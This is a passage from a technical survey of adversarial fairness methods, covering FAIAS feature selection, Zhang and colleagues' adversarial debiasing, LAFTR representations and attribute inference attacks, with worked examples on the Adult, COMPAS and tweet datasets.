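| 80% | 0.477 | 0.426 |
| 90% | 0.477 | 0.289 |

Up to a match of about 73%, the sensitivity term outweighs the accuracy term, and the selector does better without the message. Above that, accuracy outweighs sensitivity, and the selector does better with it. Showing $a$ openly would give the selector the same loss as the message, but anyone inspecting the selection probabilities would notice that the column for sex was visible, while they would have no reason to suspect weekly hours. An overconfident predictor makes the message less useful to the selector, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily in the selector's accuracy term.

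Using the message helps the predictor at every match rate in the table, because it can then make its two passes agree without losing accuracy. As with a visible proxy, the sensitivity loss can be close to zero even when the predictions follow group membership.

Neither FAIAS paper's main text reports a test for whether the selector passes information through the mask. Wang and Huang (2019) did not need one because their selector was fixed. Jang and colleagues say one advantage of their method is that selection can depend on the person, which would let it find different proxies for different people. Their algorithm starts every selector parameter at 1, which would suit a fixed selector, but it also computes the selection probabilities from each person's features. If their trained selector varied between people, their results would need this test.

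To test whether the mask reveals $a$, an auditor can train a new classifier to predict $a$ from the mask alone and check whether it does better than a guess made without the mask. A second classifier should receive the masked features, as the predictor does. Jethani and colleagues reject this kind of retraining as a way to judge explanations, because the new network can learn the selector's code. That ability makes retraining useful in a fairness audit, which needs to detect any code that reveals $a$.

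The remedies used in explanation methods only partly solve this problem. A predictor trained on random masks, as in REAL-X, would not learn that a missing value for hours means "woman". But the pattern would remain in the filtered data, and another predictor trained on those data could learn it.

Filling the gaps with random values would defeat the simple code, since random hours look the same for men and women. But a selector that also has access to the hours can still reveal sex. It shows a man's hours only when they are above the median and a woman's only when they are below, and random values replace the rest. The predictor then receives a number above the median for 75% of men and 25% of women, so it can guess a person's sex correctly 75% of the time. The no-leakage proof for Hide&Seek does not cover this case because it treats the set of visible features as fixed, whereas here that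 set depends on the values the selector hides.

A fixed selector rules out all of these codes, but it treats each feature as equally revealing for everyone. The alternative is to penalise the selector during training for passing sensitive information through its choice of features. *DADI* (2019) describes a fairness method that chooses features for each person while an adversary tries to predict the sensitive feature from the selected set. The selector is rewarded when the adversary fails, so this discourages choices that reveal the sensitive feature, but only if the adversary learns to decode them.

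## An adversary that reads the predictions

In the selector games, no player tries to guess a person's group, so a predictor can keep using a proxy for that group after the sensitivity loss has reached zero. Zhang and colleagues add an adversary that tries to guess the group from the predictor's output, and they train the predictor to make those guesses fail.

### What the adversary receives

The adversary's input depends on the fairness measure:

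- For demographic parity, it receives only the prediction $\hat y$.
- For equalized odds, it receives $\hat y$ and the true outcome $y$. It can already learn from $y$ that most high earners are men, say, so $\hat y$ improves its guesses only by adding information about the group beyond what $y$ gives.
- Equality of opportunity is the part of equalized odds that concerns a single outcome, such as equal true positive rates among high earners. For this measure the adversary trains only on people with that outcome.

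In all three cases, $\hat y$ is the predicted probability rather than the yes-or-no label, because the label jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and would give no gradient for training the predictor.

### The projection term

The adversary adjusts its own parameters $\psi$ by ordinary gradient descent on its loss $L_A$. The predictor, with parameters $\phi$, has to combine two gradients: $\mathbf{g}_P$, the gradient of its prediction loss $L_P$, and $\mathbf{g}_A$, the gradient of the adversary's loss, both taken with respect to $\phi$. It takes a small step in the direction opposite to

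$$\mathbf{g}_P \;-\; \frac{\mathbf{g}_P \cdot \mathbf{g}_A}{\|\mathbf{g}_A\|^2}\,\mathbf{g}_A \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbf{g}_A.$$

The middle term is the projection of $\mathbf{g}_P$ onto $\mathbf{g}_A$. Subtracting it leaves only the part of the accuracy gradient that has no effect on the adversary. The last term increases the adversary's loss, with a strength $\alpha$ that the user sets.

Suppose $\mathbf{g}_P = (3, 4)$, $\mathbf{g}_A = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$. The table gives the resulting changes in the two losses, in units of the step size.

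| Update | Direction | Change in $L_P$ | Change in $L_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | (3, 4) | −25 | −3 |
| Without the projection term | (2, 4) | −22 | −2 |
| With the projection term | (−1, 4) | −13 | +1 |

Without the projection, the predictor helps the adversary it is supposed to work against, because the accuracy term outweighs the fairness term. An $\alpha$ above 3 would prevent that here, but the necessary value changes from step to step. With the projection, a small step raises the adversary's loss for any positive $\alpha$. The $\alpha$ term is still necessary because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, without it the noise in the gradients would probably lead the predictor to help the adversary.

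When the two aims agree, the projection makes the update less effective at both. If $\mathbf{g}_P$ were $(-3, 4)$, the plain update would raise the adversary's loss by 4 and lower the prediction loss by 28. The projected update would raise the adversary's loss by only 1 and lower the prediction loss by only 19.

### What the propositions prove

Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee in two stages. Let $\phi_0$ be a predictor that gives everyone the same output, and $\psi_0$ the best adversary that ignores the prediction. Proposition 1 assumes that $L_A$ is convex (bowl-shaped) in $\psi$ and concave (dome-shaped) in $\phi$, and that the players converge to some $\phi^*$ and $\psi^*$. The adversary then gains nothing from reading the predictions:

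$$L_A(\phi^*, \psi_0) \ge L_A(\phi^*, \psi^*) \ge L_A(\phi_0, \psi^*) \ge L_A(\phi_0, \psi_0) = L_A(\phi^*, \psi_0).$$

The first step holds because a converged adversary cannot do better by switching to $\psi_0$. The second holds because a converged predictor cannot make the adversary perform worse by moving towards $\phi_0$. The third holds because $\psi_0$ is the best adversary when the output is constant, and the final equality holds because $\psi_0$ ignores the output. The two ends are equal, so every quantity between them has the same value.

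The second step depends on the projection term. The first two terms of the update sum to a vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{g}_A$, and the third term is parallel to $\mathbf{g}_A$, so the third cannot cancel the other two. The predictor therefore stops changing only where $\mathbf{g}_A = 0$, which under concavity is where the adversary's loss is highest. Without the projection, it could also stop where $\mathbf{g}_P = \alpha\,\mathbf{g}_A$, a compromise that leaves some information about the group in the predictions.

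The same algebra makes the convergence assumption very strong. When $\mathbf{g}_A$ is zero, the update is just $\mathbf{g}_P$, so training can converge only if $\mathbf{g}_P$ is zero too. With $\alpha$ and the step size fixed, the predictor can therefore settle only where no small change would improve its accuracy. For logistic regression, that is the model trained without an adversary. If that model is unfair, the predictor has no fair point at which to settle, and only shrinking the steps can make training stop.

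Concavity fails in simple cases too. If the predictor's score is a weighted sum of features and the adversary is a logistic regression on that score, $L_A$ is convex in $\phi$, whereas the proof needs it to be concave. The predictor can then raise $L_A$ without limit against a fixed adversary that uses the score, by making its scores more and more extreme in the direction that misleads the adversary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks do not satisfy their assumptions, but argue that no proof is possible without assumptions of this kind.

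In Proposition 2, the best possible adversary has a loss equal to the conditional entropy $H(a \mid \hat y)$, the uncertainty about the group that remains once the prediction is known. If this equals $H(a)$, the uncertainty without the prediction, then $\hat y$ and $a$ are independent, which is demographic parity. For the 200 employees, $H(a)$ is 0.693 nats and $H(a \mid \hat y)$ under the manager rule is 0.607, so an optimal adversary would detect the dependence. Proposition 3 makes the same argument for equalized odds, with both entropies conditioned on $y$.

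This works only if the adversary is optimal. Suppose a predictor gives everyone in one group a probability of 0.6, and gives half the other group 0.2 and the other half 1.0. The averages are equal, so an adversary limited to linear regression can't use the predictions to tell the groups apart. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the predictor selects all of the first group and half of the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that a linear adversary removes linear relationships.

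### Cancelling a proxy

The paper's artificial example shows how differently this game and FAIAS treat a proxy. The sensitive feature $r$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity $v$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $r$ and variance 1, and $u$ and $w$ are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $v$ and variance 1. The outcome $y$ is 1 if $w$ is above 0. The predictor receives $r$ and $u$, and $u$ is both a proxy for $r$ and a useful measurement of $v$.

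Ordinary logistic regression learns a score of about $0.7u + 0.7r$. With the adversary, the score becomes about $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$. The selection rates and accuracies below are calculated from the distributions, using a probability of one half as the selection threshold.

| Predictor | Selected ($r=0$ / $r=1$) | Correct ($r=0$ / $r=1$) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% / 92% | 67% / 78% | 72% |
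| Uses $u$, ignores $r$ | 61% / 84% | 66% / 77% | 71% |
| Ignores both | 100% / 100% | 50% / 76% | 63% |
| Debiased | 76% / 76% | 63% / 75% | 69% |

The negative weight on $r$ cancels the information $u$ carries about $r$. Since $u$ is centred on $r$, the difference $u - r$ has the same distribution in both groups, and so does the whole score.

FAIAS would penalise this use of $r$. For a person with $r = 1$ and $u = 0$, the debiased model outputs 65% when $r$ is hidden (replaced with 0) and 50% when it is shown. The sensitivity loss penalises the predictor for this change, although it equalises the groups. A FAIAS predictor with zero sensitivity loss ignores $r$, so the selector can only choose between the second and third rows of the table, or a random mixture of them. If the predictor outputs correct probabilities in both passes, adding $r$ changes its output by 0.13 on average with $u$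 hidden and by 0.06 with $u$ shown, so the 2019 selector would hide $u$ and everyone would receive the same prediction. The 2024 accuracy term pushes the selector towards showing $u$, and so towards the blindness equilibrium.

The debiased model achieves parity by treating people with the same $u$ differently. The ordinary model selects people with $r = 0$ if $u$ is above 0 and people with $r = 1$ if $u$ is above −1. Debiasing swaps the two cut-offs, which changes the result only for people with $u$ between −1 and 0. As a result, 26% of people with $r = 0$ are newly selected, and 16% of people with $r = 1$ are no longer selected.

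Such a rule is hard to defend where law or policy forbids using the sensitive feature in individual decisions, even if its statistics are good. A FAIAS predictor that ignores $r$ would comply, but with $u$ visible it would leave a gap of 23 points. Zhang and colleagues note that access to the sensitive feature is "not strictly necessary" for their predictor, although the adversary needs it during training. In this example, though, a logistic predictor that receives only $u$ can reach parity only by ignoring $u$. A more flexible one could select people by how far $u$ is from 0.5, a distance that has the same distribution in both groups, but it would treat very high and very low values alike.

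With many features, a predictor could also estimate the group from some proxies and use the estimate to offset other proxies. The toolkit OxonFair does something similar openly. According to Defrance and colleagues, when people's real groups are unavailable at decision time, it can infer them and adjust the cut-offs accordingly. A fairness score cannot determine whether a rule against using the sensitive feature allows such an estimate.

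The method also works when the sensitive variable is a number instead of a group. Zhang and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, to complete analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to ...". The adversary tried to recover the answer's position along a "gender direction" in the vector space. Debiasing changed the top completions from "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" to "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". The removal was incomplete, since the direction that the model learned to subtract had a cosine similarity of about 0.57 with the gender direction, where 1 would be a full match.

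### Who bears the change on Adult

On real data, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds between men and women in the Adult dataset. The predictor was a logistic regression with sex among its inputs. The adversary was nearly as simple and could sharpen the predicted probability into almost a yes-or-no label, then combine it with the true outcome.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
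|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Share labelled high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Of the 590 high-earning women in the test set, the debiased model found 327, two more than before. It equalised the false negative rates by missing another 222 high-earning men. It also labelled 193 more low-earning women and 164 fewer low-earning men as high earners.

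If a lender used these labels to grant loans, almost all the women who newly qualified would have actual incomes that did not support the decision. Whether the loans helped them would depend on whether they could repay. Debiasing also made the label less reliable for women than for men. Before debiasing, about three quarters of the women and of the men labelled high earners really were high earners. Afterwards, 51% of the women and 78% of the men were.

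The remaining gaps in error rates, 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points, are not statistically significant. But with only 590 high-earning women, the test would probably miss a three-point gap in the false negative rates. The figures also come from one training run with the adversary and one without, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Getting the training to work

At first, the Adult model got stuck in local minima, settings from which no small change helps, and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues improved this by raising $\alpha$ as $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the training step, and shrinking the predictor's step size in proportion to $1/t$ to prevent divergence. By step 10,000, $\alpha$ is 100, the step size is a ten-thousandth of its initial value, and their product is a hundredth of its initial value. This fits the analysis of the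 update above. The growing $\alpha$ gives fairness increasing priority over accuracy, while the smaller steps halt a predictor that has no fair point at which to settle.

The adversary could get stuck in a local minimum where it ignored the prediction, so its design prevents the weight on the prediction from being zero. Zhang and colleagues still describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", with poor settings quickly leading to divergence.

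Current software comes with the same warnings. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, offers the method for both demographic parity and equalized odds, whereas AIF360's version targets only demographic parity. Fairlearn's guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, warns of divergence, vanishing gradients and "mode collapse", in which the predictor gives nearly everyone the same answer. It recommends networks with one hidden layer, slow training and frequent checks on validation data.

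The guide's examples on the Adult dataset show how much can go wrong. They treat low income as the positive class, so the figures here are converted to the share of people predicted to be high earners.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings: labelled high earners | 2.1% | 51.5% |
| Default settings: accuracy | 90.6% | 72.3% |
| Tuned: labelled high earners | 25.7% | 12.9% |
| Tuned: accuracy | 82.3% | 78.9% |

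The default run has a gap of 49 points, almost three times that of Zhang and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression. Tuning reduces the gap to 13 points but reverses its direction, so the model labels women high earners at about twice the rate of men. In Zhang and colleagues' test set, only 11% of women are high earners, compared with 30% of men. Labelling every woman a low earner would have been more accurate for women than the tuned model was. Fairlearn presents the tuned run as an improvement, which it is by the absolute size of the gap, but the run never met the example's stopping condition of a gap below 3 points. Its predictor also ends in a sigmoid layer, which the guide elsewhere tells users to leave out, so the run may understate what the method can do.

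*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) also found adversarial training unreliable. It compared an adversarial method with two direct penalties on the Adult dataset, using sex as the sensitive feature. One penalises the difference between the groups' average predictions, and the other, which the paper proposes, compares the full distributions of their predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
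|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 81.6 ± 1.3% | 16.3 ± 7.5 points | 14.2 ± 8.6 points |
| Penalty on averages | 82.4 ± 0.4% | 1.3 ± 1.0 points | 20.2 ± 1.1 points |
| Penalty on distributions | 83.0 ± 0.5% | 2.1 ± 0.9 points | 2.4 ± 1.2 points |

The large spread in the adversary's results matters as much as their average, because a user who trains one model cannot know which result to expect. The comparison may be unfair to the adversary, though, because its listed settings are fixed strengths between 0.5 and 3.5, with no sign of the growing $\alpha$ that Zhang and colleagues found necessary.

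### Adjusting a finished model

Researchers usually separate methods that change training from methods that change a finished model's outputs. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still uses adversarial debiasing as its example of the first kind and the group-specific cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues as its example of the second. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, move the adversary from the first category to the second. They leave the original model alone and train a second model to produce an adjustment $\delta(\mathbf{x})$ for each person:

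$$\min_{\delta}\; L\bigl(\hat y + \delta(\mathbf{x}),\, \hat y\bigr) + \lambda\, L_{fair}\bigl(\hat y + \delta(\mathbf{x})\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the adjusted prediction close to the original, and the second grows as the adversary's guesses improve. Neither term uses true outcomes, so a company could adjust a model it had bought using data on people whose groups it knows but whose outcomes it does not. This works only for measures such as demographic parity, because an adversary for equalized odds needs the true outcome.

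For linear regression, Eberhard and colleagues prove that replacing the outcomes with the original predictions makes no difference if the fairness loss is convex and no feature is redundant. The adjusted model is then identical to one trained with the fairness loss from the start. The errors of a fitted linear regression are uncorrelated with its inputs, so a linear adjustment could not have learned anything more from the outcomes. For other models, they only bound the difference, assuming that training finds the best possible solution.

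Their experiments used boosted decision trees with a logistic regression as the adversary, and left the projection term out of the update. They averaged their results over 50 random seeds with five splits each, and tuned both methods until the two groups received favourable predictions at nearly equal rates.

| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Original accuracy | Adversary during training | Adjustment afterwards |
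|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (age) | 70.55% | 69.80% | 69.77% |
| Adult (sex) | 80.36% | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| COMPAS (race) | 66.29% | 65.88% | 65.84% |

The two approaches are almost indistinguishable, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. As with FairCFS, approving everybody in German Credit would do at least as well as either method. On Adult, the original model labelled almost no women as high earners and was nearly six points less accurate than Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression. COMPAS provides the most convincing evidence. Eberhard and colleagues also call their target, equal rates of favourable predictions, "equalized odds", but it is demographic parity.

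### Guessing the group from the outputs

The adversary in the game is a weak test of whether the sensitive information has been removed, because the predictor was trained specifically to defeat that adversary. A better test is to train a new classifier to infer the sensitive information from the finished predictor's outputs. Privacy researchers call this an attribute inference attack.

In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) ran such attacks on census, COMPAS, medical and face-image data. They removed race and sex from the predictor's inputs and tried to infer them from its predictions. They measured success by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses averaged over the two groups, so random guessing scores about 50%.

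How private a predictor appears depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. On the census data, an attack with the usual cut-off of 0.5 inferred race with 50% balanced accuracy, which would suggest perfect privacy. When Aalmoes and colleagues chose the cut-off to suit the unequal group sizes, the same kind of attack reached 61% for race and 68% for sex. After adversarial debiasing, even the stronger attack's balanced accuracy fell to around 50% on all four datasets, but the predictors also became significantly less accurate at their own task.

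Aalmoes and colleagues prove an exact limit for attackers who see only yes-or-no labels. Such an attacker can always guess the same group, or can guess one group for "yes" and the other for "no". The best of these rules has a balanced accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 + |P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 1) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid a = 0)|\bigr).$$

The manager rule's 40-point gap gives 70%. Zhang and colleagues' Adult labels give 58.6% before debiasing and 55.0% after it. The result after debiasing is still above chance because they aimed for equalized odds, which usually rules out demographic parity. Aalmoes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for attacks.

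Probabilities can reveal more than labels. In the artificial example, an adversary can identify $r$ correctly 71% of the time from the ordinary model's labels and 76% of the time from its scores. For the debiased model both figures are 50%, because its scores are independent of $r$. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that, in general, attacks on the probabilities can do no better than chance if and only if the probabilities are independent of the group.

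That guarantee covers one model at a time. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what an attacker can learn by seeing a model's predictions both before and after a fairness intervention. The models learned to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs from training data in which one sex outnumbered the other nine to one. Attacks on the original model's outputs inferred sex with 56.5% accuracy, and attacks on the fairer model's outputs with 47.5%. An attacker who saw both sets of outputs reached 75.2%, and attackers who could read the internal layers did better still. The fairer model came from a method that blends training examples, but Tian and colleagues report the same pattern for adversarial training.

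In the artificial example, an attacker can identify everybody's group with certainty by comparing the two scores, even though the debiased score alone reveals nothing about it. Dividing the ordinary score by 0.7 gives $u + r$, and dividing the debiased score by 0.6 and subtracting 1 gives $u - r$. Half the difference between these results is $r$, which identifies the group.

Tian and colleagues suggest several defences. They consider releasing only labels strong protection, but in the artificial example this still exposes the 21% of people whose label changed, because labels change in opposite directions in the two groups. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence, cut the two-model attack from 75.2% to 57.3% but somewhat lowered accuracy on the main task. The most direct defence is never to release the original model's predictions. That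 conflicts with the design of Eberhard and colleagues' adjuster, which reports each person's original prediction alongside the adjustment, a feature they claim as an advantage.

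## An adversary that reads the representation

An adversary that reads the predictions protects only one predictor, so the adversarial training has to be repeated for each new predictor trained on the same data. Edwards and Storkey, and later Madras and colleagues, therefore have the adversary read the representation, one step earlier. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells representations to companies, some of which care only about accuracy while others may want to discriminate. If the representation contains no information about the sensitive feature, neither kind of buyer can use it to favour one group on average.

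That argument is sound if the representation is independent of the group, but training seldom produces such a representation. When researchers trained new classifiers to recover the sensitive feature from finished representations, the classifiers often did better than chance, and in one comparison they recovered it perfectly.

### Encoder, predictor and adversary

The encoder is the network that turns a person's features $\mathbf{x}$ into the representation $z$. Two further networks receive $z$. The predictor, which many papers call the task head, estimates the outcome $y$. The adversary outputs $h(z)$, its estimate of the probability that $a = 1$. Edwards and Storkey add a decoder, which tries to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ from $z$. Together the four networks play the game

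$$\min_{\text{encoder, predictor, decoder}}\;\; \max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; \gamma E + \alpha C + \beta D.$$

$E$ is the predictor's cross-entropy, $C$ is the squared error of the reconstruction, and $D$ measures how well the adversary guesses the group:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\bigl[a \ln h(z) + (1 - a)\ln(1 - h(z))\bigr].$$

$D$ is 0 when the adversary is certain and right about everyone. With two equal groups, it is −0.69 when the adversary gives everyone even odds. The adversary's updates raise $D$ and the encoder's lower it. An encoder trained on $D$ alone could give every person the same $z$. That representation would be perfectly fair but useless, so the objective needs at least one of the other terms. The decoder helps with tasks that nobody has specified yet, because it rewards the encoder for keeping whatever describes a person.

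Edwards and Storkey alternate between updating the adversary on one small batch of data and updating the other three networks on the next. They found that the encoder gets weak gradients when the adversary is too good and uninformative gradients when the adversary is too poor.

### Gradient reversal

Many later systems replace the alternation with a gradient-reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 for models that must work on more than one kind of data. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes $z$ forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ before the gradient reaches the encoder. A single backward pass then trains the adversary to guess better and the encoder to make it guess worse, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts.

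Suppose $z$ is a single number, equal to 0.5 for a certain man, and the adversary assigns "man" the probability $1/(1 + e^{-wz})$, which is 73% when $w = 2$. The gradient of the adversary's loss is −0.134 with respect to $w$ and −0.538 with respect to $z$. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ rises to 2.013. A gradient reversal layer with $\lambda = 1$ flips the sign of the gradient for $z$, so the encoder receives +0.538 and lowers $z$ to about 0.446. Without the layer, training would raise $z$ to about 0.554, making him easier to identify as a man.

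### What independence would guarantee

Madras and colleagues call their version LAFTR, for "Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations". It keeps the four networks and the alternating updates but replaces $D$ with a score that matches the chosen measure of fairness. For demographic parity, the score reduces to the difference between the adversary's average output in the two groups:

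$$S_{DP} = \mathbb{E}[h(z) \mid a = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h(z) \mid a = 0].$$

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, and the score adds up the same difference among people with each outcome:

$$S_{EO} = \sum_{y \in \{0, 1\}} \Bigl( \mathbb{E}[h(z, y) \mid a = 1, y] - \mathbb{E}[h(z, y) \mid a = 0, y] \Bigr).$$

Equality of opportunity keeps only one of the two terms. The score averages within each group first, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

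The guarantee holds because an adversary could use the predictions of any yes-or-no classifier $g$ that a buyer might train on $z$. If $g$ predicts yes more often for group 1, the adversary could output the same predictions, and $S_{DP}$ would equal the gap in positive predictions. If $g$ predicts yes more often for group 0, the adversary could output the opposite predictions, and $S_{DP}$ would again equal the size of the gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high, so its score is an upper limit on the gap of every classifier trained on $z$. For the 200 employees, the best adversary would score 0.40 on a representation that held only a person's occupation, so no later classifier could have a gap above 40 percentage points. If the best adversary scored zero, every later classifier would satisfy demographic parity.

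This guarantee requires the best possible adversary, and the one in training may be far from that. A weaker adversary's score shows only that some classifier has a gap at least that large. Edwards and Storkey's corresponding bound makes this limit explicit, because it covers only later classifiers of a kind that the adversary could have been.

If a representation is independent of the group, any predictor that uses only that representation satisfies demographic parity, even on a new task. The earlier example of a coin toss that matches the outcome in only one group shows that such a predictor may still violate equalized odds.

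The buyer must also have no other information. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, a buyer who knows the group $r$ from another source can add $r$ back to $u - r$ and recover $u$, the proxy.

Madras and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy in $D$ can mislead an adversary when one group is much larger. In their example, 95% of people belong to group 0, and the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The best yes-or-no guess is "group 0" for everyone, regardless of the bit, so an adversary judged by its guesses appears to find nothing. The group-averaged score is 0.37. The example somewhat overstates the problem for training, because the encoder's gradient comes from the adversary's probabilities. These still differ, at 3% and 40%, and provide a weak signal: using the bit lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.199 to 0.167. The problem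 is more serious for anyone who later tests a representation by plain accuracy.

### The early results

Edwards and Storkey compared their method with LFR, a 2013 method by Zemel and colleagues that describes each person by probabilities of belonging to a set of clusters. They used the Adult dataset and about 100,000 US hospital records. For the hospital records, the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive feature was whether the patient was white. They ran each method with 100 random settings on each of five data splits, and scored it by accuracy minus a multiple of the gap in positive predictions between groups. The adversarial method scored higher on both datasets at every multiple they tried. They did not test whether a new classifier could recover the sensitive feature from the representation on either dataset. They also trained a network to remove printed names from photographs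 of faces without showing it the same photograph with and without the name.

The strongest early evidence for reuse came from LAFTR. Madras and colleagues used insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients and treated whether a patient was over or under 70 as the sensitive feature. They trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers on its output to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that had not been used to train the encoder. The table shows averages over the ten kinds of claim. The gap is the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between the age groups, and the last column gives the accuracy of a new network that predicted the age group from the representation.

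| What the later classifier received | Average gap over ten tasks | Age group guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The original data | 0.26 | |
| Representation from ordinary training | 0.24 | 78.7% |
| Representation from training with a fairness penalty on the predictions | 0.23 | 78.4% |
| Representation from training with an adversary on the predictions | 0.25 | 78.6% or 78.7% |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 76.1% |

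LAFTR lowered the gap on all ten later tasks compared with the original data, while debiasing the predictions barely helped. This result is empirical, since the theorem does not cover equalized odds on new outcomes.

The last column already showed that some information about age remained after LAFTR. Guessing the larger age group for everyone would have been right about 74% of the time. The guesser beat that by nearly 5 points after ordinary training and by about 2 after LAFTR, which is an improvement over the alternatives, as Madras and colleagues say. But because one group was three times the size of the other, plain accuracy can greatly understate how much information remained.

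### A fresh attacker on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) centred *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* on the attack. They trained encoders on tweets for two harmless tasks: predicting whether a tweet's emojis were positive or negative, and whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive features were the writer's race, sex and age. The race labels came from an earlier model that used location and wording, so they partly describe dialect. The training sets held at least 160,000 tweets, with another 10,000 for testing. They balanced every combination so that blind guessing would be right half the time.

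Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder against an adversary with one hidden layer, which received the encoder's representation through a gradient-reversal layer. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new network with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. In the race and sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while the attacker reached 56.0%.

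| Encoder's task | Sensitive feature | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mentions | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

An attacker with 56% accuracy identifies few individuals with any confidence, but that accuracy still matters because the attacker is itself a yes-or-no classifier on the representation. By Aalmoes and colleagues' formula, 56% accuracy means a 12-point gap between groups in the attacker's rate of positive answers, and 63.1% means a 26-point gap. A buyer who wanted to discriminate could produce a gap at least that large.

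The conditions also favoured the defence, because the attacker trained on the same representations that the encoder had learned to clean. On 166,000 new tweets in the race and sentiment experiment, the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7%.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, which helped for sex and age at some sizes but never for race in the sentiment task. A larger $\lambda$ gave mixed results, and at $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment predictor learned nothing. Using five adversaries at once reduced the race attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the main task could not be trained. When they made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, as it might in real records, the attacker reached 60.6% against one standard adversary. Wider adversaries did worse, leaving the attacker at 64% to 69%. No setting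 in any of their experiments removed all the sensitive information.

### Why the adversary's own score misleads

The adversary and the attacker had the same design and training data, so the adversary was large enough to recover what the attacker recovered. But the attacker trained on a fixed representation long enough to learn it, while the adversary had to learn one that changed at every step.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that $z$ is +1 for every man and −1 for every woman, and that the adversary guesses "man" whenever $z$ is positive, so it is always right. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is always wrong, although $z$ still reveals gender perfectly. If the adversary then relearns the sign and the encoder swaps it again, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, while an attacker trained on any frozen version of the encoder would score 100%. In Elazar and Goldberg's training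 curves, the adversary's accuracy fluctuated around 50%. This is consistent with sign-swapping but doesn't prove it, because an encoder that had removed the information would produce similar curves.

The adversary's design can also limit what the game removes. In the earlier example of two features $b$ and $c$ that reveal $a$ only in combination, a logistic regression gives everyone even odds, while a small network with a hidden layer predicts $a$ correctly for everyone. A representation trained against the logistic regression could therefore keep both features.

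Rare signals are another weak point. Elazar and Goldberg found that tweets on which ten separately trained attackers agreed contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers were split. They suspect that a rare word receives too few updates during training for the encoder to learn to neutralise it.

They ruled out overfitting, the most familiar explanation. If the encoder had removed the sensitive information from its training tweets but failed to do so on new ones, an attacker trained and tested within the training set should have scored 50%. The attacker scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. They conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" without a separate attack.

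### Recovery with 100% accuracy

Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, ran this kind of attack on LAFTR. They trained LAFTR on Adult, COMPAS and the same insurance records at penalty strengths up to 10,000, averaging over ten runs, and trained new classifiers to guess sex, race or age group. The classifiers reached 100% accuracy, even at strong penalties. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 50%, 66% and 76% of the time in their test sets.

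Records like these rarely determine a person's race exactly, so a perfect score suggests that the encoder received the sensitive feature and passed it on. LAFTR's design allows this. In Madras and colleagues' experiments, the encoder received $a$ as an input, which lets it subtract the group's influence from a proxy, as in $u - r$, but also lets it copy $a$ into the representation in a form that the adversary misses. Madras and colleagues measured a much lower 76.1% on the insurance data, but the two teams used different networks and settings, so neither figure describes LAFTR in general, and each trained encoder needs its own test. Deka and Sutherland were promoting a competing method, but even if they had tuned LAFTR carelessly, their attack on the resulting representation would still be valid.

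Deka and Sutherland's own method uses a statistical test instead of an adversary. It trains the encoder until the test can no longer tell a batch of representations from one group apart from a batch from the other. New classifiers trained on these representations did no better than always guessing the larger group. The one-bit example above would pass the same check despite its gap of 37 points, so they added a stricter test, which compares whole batches of 64 people and can detect differences too small to classify any one person. They found it far more sensitive than classification accuracy.

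### Can a deterministic network forget?

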